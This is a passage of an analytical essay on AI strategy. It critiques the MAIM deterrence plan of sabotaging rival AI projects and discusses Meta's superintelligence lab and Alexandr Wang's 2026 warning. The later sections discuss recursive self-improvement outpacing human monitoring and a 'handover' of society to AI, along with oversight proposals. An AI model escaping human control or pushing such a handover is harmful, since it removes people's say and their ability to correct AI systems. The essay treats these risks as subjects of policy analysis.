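The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks this line comes far too late. Its founder called in 2023 for an international halt to frontier AI that states would enforce with airstrikes if necessary. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that once AIs can do all the research, very little separates an acceptable project from a decisive advantage. There may also be no clear moment when a developer crosses the line, because AI takes over research gradually and a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney make the same point about small steps in *Mutual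 sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. This is a good point, but a blackout happens on a particular day. If a lab automates 60% of its research one year and 70% the next, its rivals have no comparable event to respond to. The reply is stronger where Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could use small acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

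Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line unless it can see whether the rival has crossed it, so it would need the inspections before it could make the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. The world would then lose some of the benefits of advanced AI, and MIRI's proposal is much further from Wang's politics than anything in the paper.

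### Sabotage and escalation

A developer that discovers sabotage can restart training from a saved copy. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those it could have reached. He adds that in the war games he knows of, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Mowshowitz is unsure what a few months' delay would achieve. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives up its project loses it just as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

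Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a determined state might race anyway, but argue that the threat would still be useful because the state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less frightening methods. This argument mostly answers the RAND objection, since a state that avoids fully automated research can keep the rest of its AI programme. It also reduces MAIM's goal from preventing a bid for superintelligence to slowing one down.

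The more effective sabotage is, the more likely it is to start a war. Mazarr, one of the RAND authors, says in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of domination by an American superintelligence to a nuclear war now. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers learn to resist hackers, only the threat of missiles would be left.

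Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state trying to dominate everyone else is the aggressor and that sabotage is self-defence. They may be right, but each side would say this about the other. Wildeford and Delaney write that a government set on winning could threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its data centres and hide its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements, and it would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory.

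In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would take action strong enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a plan can look plausible at each step and still be more likely to fail than to work.

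### The nuclear analogy

The name MAIM is a play on Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Mazarr objects that MAD kept the peace because striking first was pointless, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able and willing to strike first.

Hendrycks has never relied much on the comparison with MAD. In March he said that he used the acronym mainly to allude to MAD, and in September he and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They added that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something they can verify. The Iranian comparison is more accurate but hardly helps their case, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them. Without the analogy to MAD, they also cannot cite MAD's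 record as reassurance.

Mowshowitz argues that MAIM would depend on what governments believe, even if it were otherwise like MAD. MAD worked because everyone knew what a nuclear bomb did. For MAIM to work, each government must believe that superintelligence is coming and would be decisive, and that its rivals think so too and would act. He notes that states have often failed to act in much clearer cases, and that North Korea built its bomb by betting correctly that nobody would stop it.

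Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated research could carry one country far ahead of the rest. Mazarr expects many small steps, with AI becoming superhuman in some fields long before others and taking years to change the military balance. If he is right, no country could win a monopoly, so neither an all-out race nor sabotage makes much sense. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States keeps up technologically and prepares for accidents and attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, similarly relies on resilience rather than on winning or slowing the race.

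Mazarr's plan includes hiding, dispersing and defending data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja would read these measures as a sign of hostile intent, whereas Mazarr thinks they would calm both sides, because neither would have to fear a surprise attack. That seems right if progress is gradual, but if one country could pull far ahead within months, the same defences would protect its bid for dominance.

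## Wang at Meta, from June 2025 to the warning of November 2026

In April 2025, a month after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, sent Wang a WhatsApp message asking whether he had time for a call. Meta, which owns Facebook, had just released its Llama 4 language models to a lukewarm reception, and Zuckerberg wanted advice. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports both men's account of what followed. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. His first piece of advice was that Meta did not need many people, only very good ones.

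In June 2025 Meta bought a non-voting 49% stake in Scale AI for $14.3 billion, which valued the whole company at about $29 billion. Wang stopped running Scale but stayed on its board. On June 30 Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Wang, then 28, the company's first chief AI officer. Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight."

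Zuckerberg and Wang have both explained the move as an attempt to catch up. In Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, Zuckerberg says he started again because Meta was not on course to reach the frontier. On the Core Memory podcast, Wang gave Llama 4's poor trajectory as his reason, according to SuanNi's summary in *Alexandr Wang on Meta*. He also discussed safety and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that people should respect), but he described the trigger as competitive.

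Some observers doubted that "superintelligence" meant much at Meta. When news of the lab broke, Fortune (2025) noted that AI companies increasingly used the word to attract talent. Two months later, Wang reorganized the division, which by then had thousands of employees, and analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors still cared mainly about products that would sell more advertising.

### What the lab has built

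The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Wang called it an appetizer. On September 8 Meta launched Muse, an app with a personal AI agent that carries out tasks for its user. Wang uses his agent to find and buy obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan. The app had more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. Muse Wonder, which Meta describes as the lab's first frontier-class model, followed on October 12.

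Meta now chooses more carefully which models to give away. In August 2026 it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Outside developers can get only the weaker of Muse Wonder's two versions through Meta's API, according to a VentureBeat headline that Witman cites. This approach fits *Superintelligence Strategy*, which accepts open weights for ordinary models but not for dangerous ones. But a company that wanted to make money from its best model might do the same, so the approach is weak evidence of Wang's influence.

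Meta's spending would make it hard for anyone in Wang's job to hold back a model that was ready to sell. The company's capital expenditure was $72.2 billion in 2025, and it expects to spend $135–145 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, notes that Meta has raised the bottom of that forecast at every quarterly report since January, when it was $115 billion. In Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a podcast episode with both men, Zuckerberg recalls deciding to spend "like, $100 billion, $200 billion" before he had seen the models. Wang remembers Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, taking him aside several times at the end of 2025 to tell him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

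### "Superintelligence is Arriving"

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 22, Wang responded with a long post on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving".

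He began by saying that the problem might be the most intellectually demanding that people had ever devised. Wang, who has often opened speeches with his childhood in Los Alamos, wrote that building an atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison. Prokerala's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026) gives more of his reasoning. His professors at MIT had told him that the hardest problems in nearly every other major field were easier, apart from difficulties with experiments, data and feedback. He reasoned that if AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, it is not held back elsewhere by a lack of intelligence. The remaining obstacles, he wrote, are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He concluded that models will be smart enough to take over all AI research, and he expected what people do over the next year to matter a great deal.

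The proof supports only part of this forecast. An AI could be intelligent enough to do AI research and still be unable to do all of it. A computer can check a formal proof without running any experiment, but a researcher with a new idea for training a large model may need weeks and a lot of computing power to find out whether it works. Wang wrote that AI's results in December 2024 on the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, had already shown that raw intelligence was no longer the bottleneck. If so, other obstacles have slowed AI down for nearly two years and could continue to. His best evidence that these obstacles are shrinking is the progress in coding, cyber capabilities and AI agents over those two years, which he also cites, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026).

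Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, reports Wang's worry that research could advance faster than people could understand or monitor it. Wang found it hard to imagine humanity controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and "equally hard" to imagine it controlling "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

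The words "fully unconstrained" allow for a slower process in which, say, people approve each new generation of models or cap the computing power that goes into it, so that part of the warning is an argument for limits. Wang put no such qualification on his remark about a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. If nobody could control such a system, limits on how it is developed would only postpone the problem, and the natural conclusion would be not to build it. Wang did not draw that conclusion. He wrote that he "strongly" believed in a future in which AI gives everyone more agency.

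He also attacked "a particular form of lazy thinking" in the industry, in which people assume superintelligence is inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. Some people in the industry hold similar views to those he attacked. Eleven days before his post, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described a conversation with somebody at a big AI lab who saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI and thought this much better than everyone dying. She had been in San Francisco for three weeks and had found the attitude common. Her evidence is anecdotal, but Nash (2026), in *Meta’s Chief AI Officer Sends Disturbing Warning*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also warned of a "gradual handover to AI" the week before Wang's post.

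A handover is a different danger from an AI that turns on its makers. Even if an AI system were reliable, honest and well-meaning, and passed every safety test, people could still end up with no say in anything important. This is presumably why Wang wrote that there was "much more at stake" than safety.

His request was much vaguer than his warning. He wanted "the whole industry" to take "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'". In the passages quoted in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Nash, Lichtenberg and Giella, 2026), he does not say which actions, and he does not propose a law, a pause, a treaty or a cap on computing power.

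### "Not inevitable"

The post had more than eight million views within half a day, and it alarmed both Democrats and conservatives. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, called it "madness" (with an expletive) and said elected officials should do everything they could to stop the labs. Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator, listed similar warnings from other AI companies and asked how many more it would take to get an "all-hands-on-deck reaction". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, asked much the same question. She wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which is far more than Wang had asked for.

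Wang answered Favreau the same day. "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable," he wrote, adding that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever". He said he was proud of Meta's safety work, that the company was investing more in safety "every day", and that it had "rigorous processes" to make sure each step was safe. He also gave two examples of restraint.

One was Meta's decision to delay the launch of its Muse model for months. Lichtenberg reports this as Wang's claim and gives no reason for the delay. Meta put off an earlier model, Behemoth, in 2025 because its leaders worried that it might not be good enough. If Muse also needed more work, the delay was ordinary product management, but it would be real evidence of restraint, especially after Li's warnings, if Meta had a finished model that would have sold well and held it back because tests showed it was dangerous.

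The other example was Zuckerberg's call for all labs, Meta included, to use "the vast majority of compute" for serving people and customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg did propose something like this in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, but his proposal is less restrained than Wang's summary suggests. According to the technology newsletter Sources, Zuckerberg expects every competitive lab to put substantial computing power into self-improvement once models are capable of it, because any lab that didn't would fall behind. He proposes building enough data centres for labs to keep up while still giving the "significant majority" of their capacity to users.

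The proposal limits the share of computing power a lab uses for self-improvement, but that share can fall while the amount rises. If a lab uses 40% of its chips for self-improvement, then triples the number of chips and cuts the share to 20%, it gives four-fifths of its capacity to customers but does 50% more self-improvement than before. The proposal would also restrict Meta less than most labs, since Meta makes its money by serving billions of users. It could still do some good if labs kept to it, because a lab that had promised most of its chips to customers could not suddenly switch all of them to self-improvement.

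### Meta on slowing down

By the time Wang posted, other people had made much more specific proposals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. In November, Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The wait would constrain recursive self-improvement, which Wang said was hard to control without a constraint. Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside the labs, and Giella reports that Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

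Zuckerberg had taken nearly the opposite position in August. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he writes that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk and let foreign models pull ahead. By that standard, a two-month wait would be far too long. But he objects mainly to delaying releases, and Amodei's wait applies to using a model to build the next one, so Meta could in principle accept it and keep selling its models. Wang endorsed neither Amodei's plan nor any other in the published parts of his post and reply.

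Meta also stayed out of a milder agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9, two weeks before Wang asked the whole industry to change course. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google did not sign either. Signing would have been an easy way for Meta to show that it wanted the industry to act together, but the text demands so little that Meta's absence does not show that it tests its models less than the signers do.

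Wang's boss, Zuckerberg, made the plainest statement of the case against Wang's position, though he was complaining about the gloom of other AI developers. In his August essay, he wondered why people who expected AI to take most jobs and leave humanity largely irrelevant were in such a "rush to build that future". Three months later Wang, whom he had hired to build superintelligence, said that he could hardly imagine people staying in control of it. Meta was then spending twice as much as the year before.

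Wang answers that the people in charge can avoid the bad outcome. If Meta gave up, several other companies would carry on, and Wang would lose whatever influence he has over how they all behave. So he can believe that the default path is terrible and still think he is right to stay, provided he uses his position to change it. The public evidence that he has done so is mostly a delay with no known cause and a proposal that lets self-improvement research grow.

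Zuckerberg also calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety, in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. He argues that if everyone has a superintelligence, no company or government can use one to dominate the rest, so a lab that sells to everybody makes the world safer. The newsletter Platformer called his essay "facile" and "self-serving". Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but told Fortune (2026) that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta designed.

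Spreading superintelligence widely is a reasonable answer to the fear that one person or state will monopolize it, but it does not address the fear in Wang's post. If people cannot control a system a thousand times smarter than they are, giving each of them one will not help. The systems might keep each other in check, but then AI would be maintaining the balance of power, which is close to the handover that Wang rejects.

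In his essay, Zuckerberg also appealed to national rivalry, as Wang used to do. He warned about foreign models and defended distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling Anthropic's models. Zuckerberg wrote that the United States "will not be able to lead" if it restricts the practice. He may be right that American companies benefit from it, but Chinese companies do too, and a restriction that worked in both countries could widen the American lead.

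Wang seems to have said much less about China since he joined Meta. The excerpts in Fortune, Newsweek and Mediaite mention neither China nor MAIM. Yet he now expects models to be intelligent enough to fully automate AI research, which was Hendrycks's example of a red line for sabotage, and he runs one of the labs where that could happen. If the paper he co-wrote with Hendrycks is right, Chinese planners should already be thinking about how to disrupt Meta's data centres.
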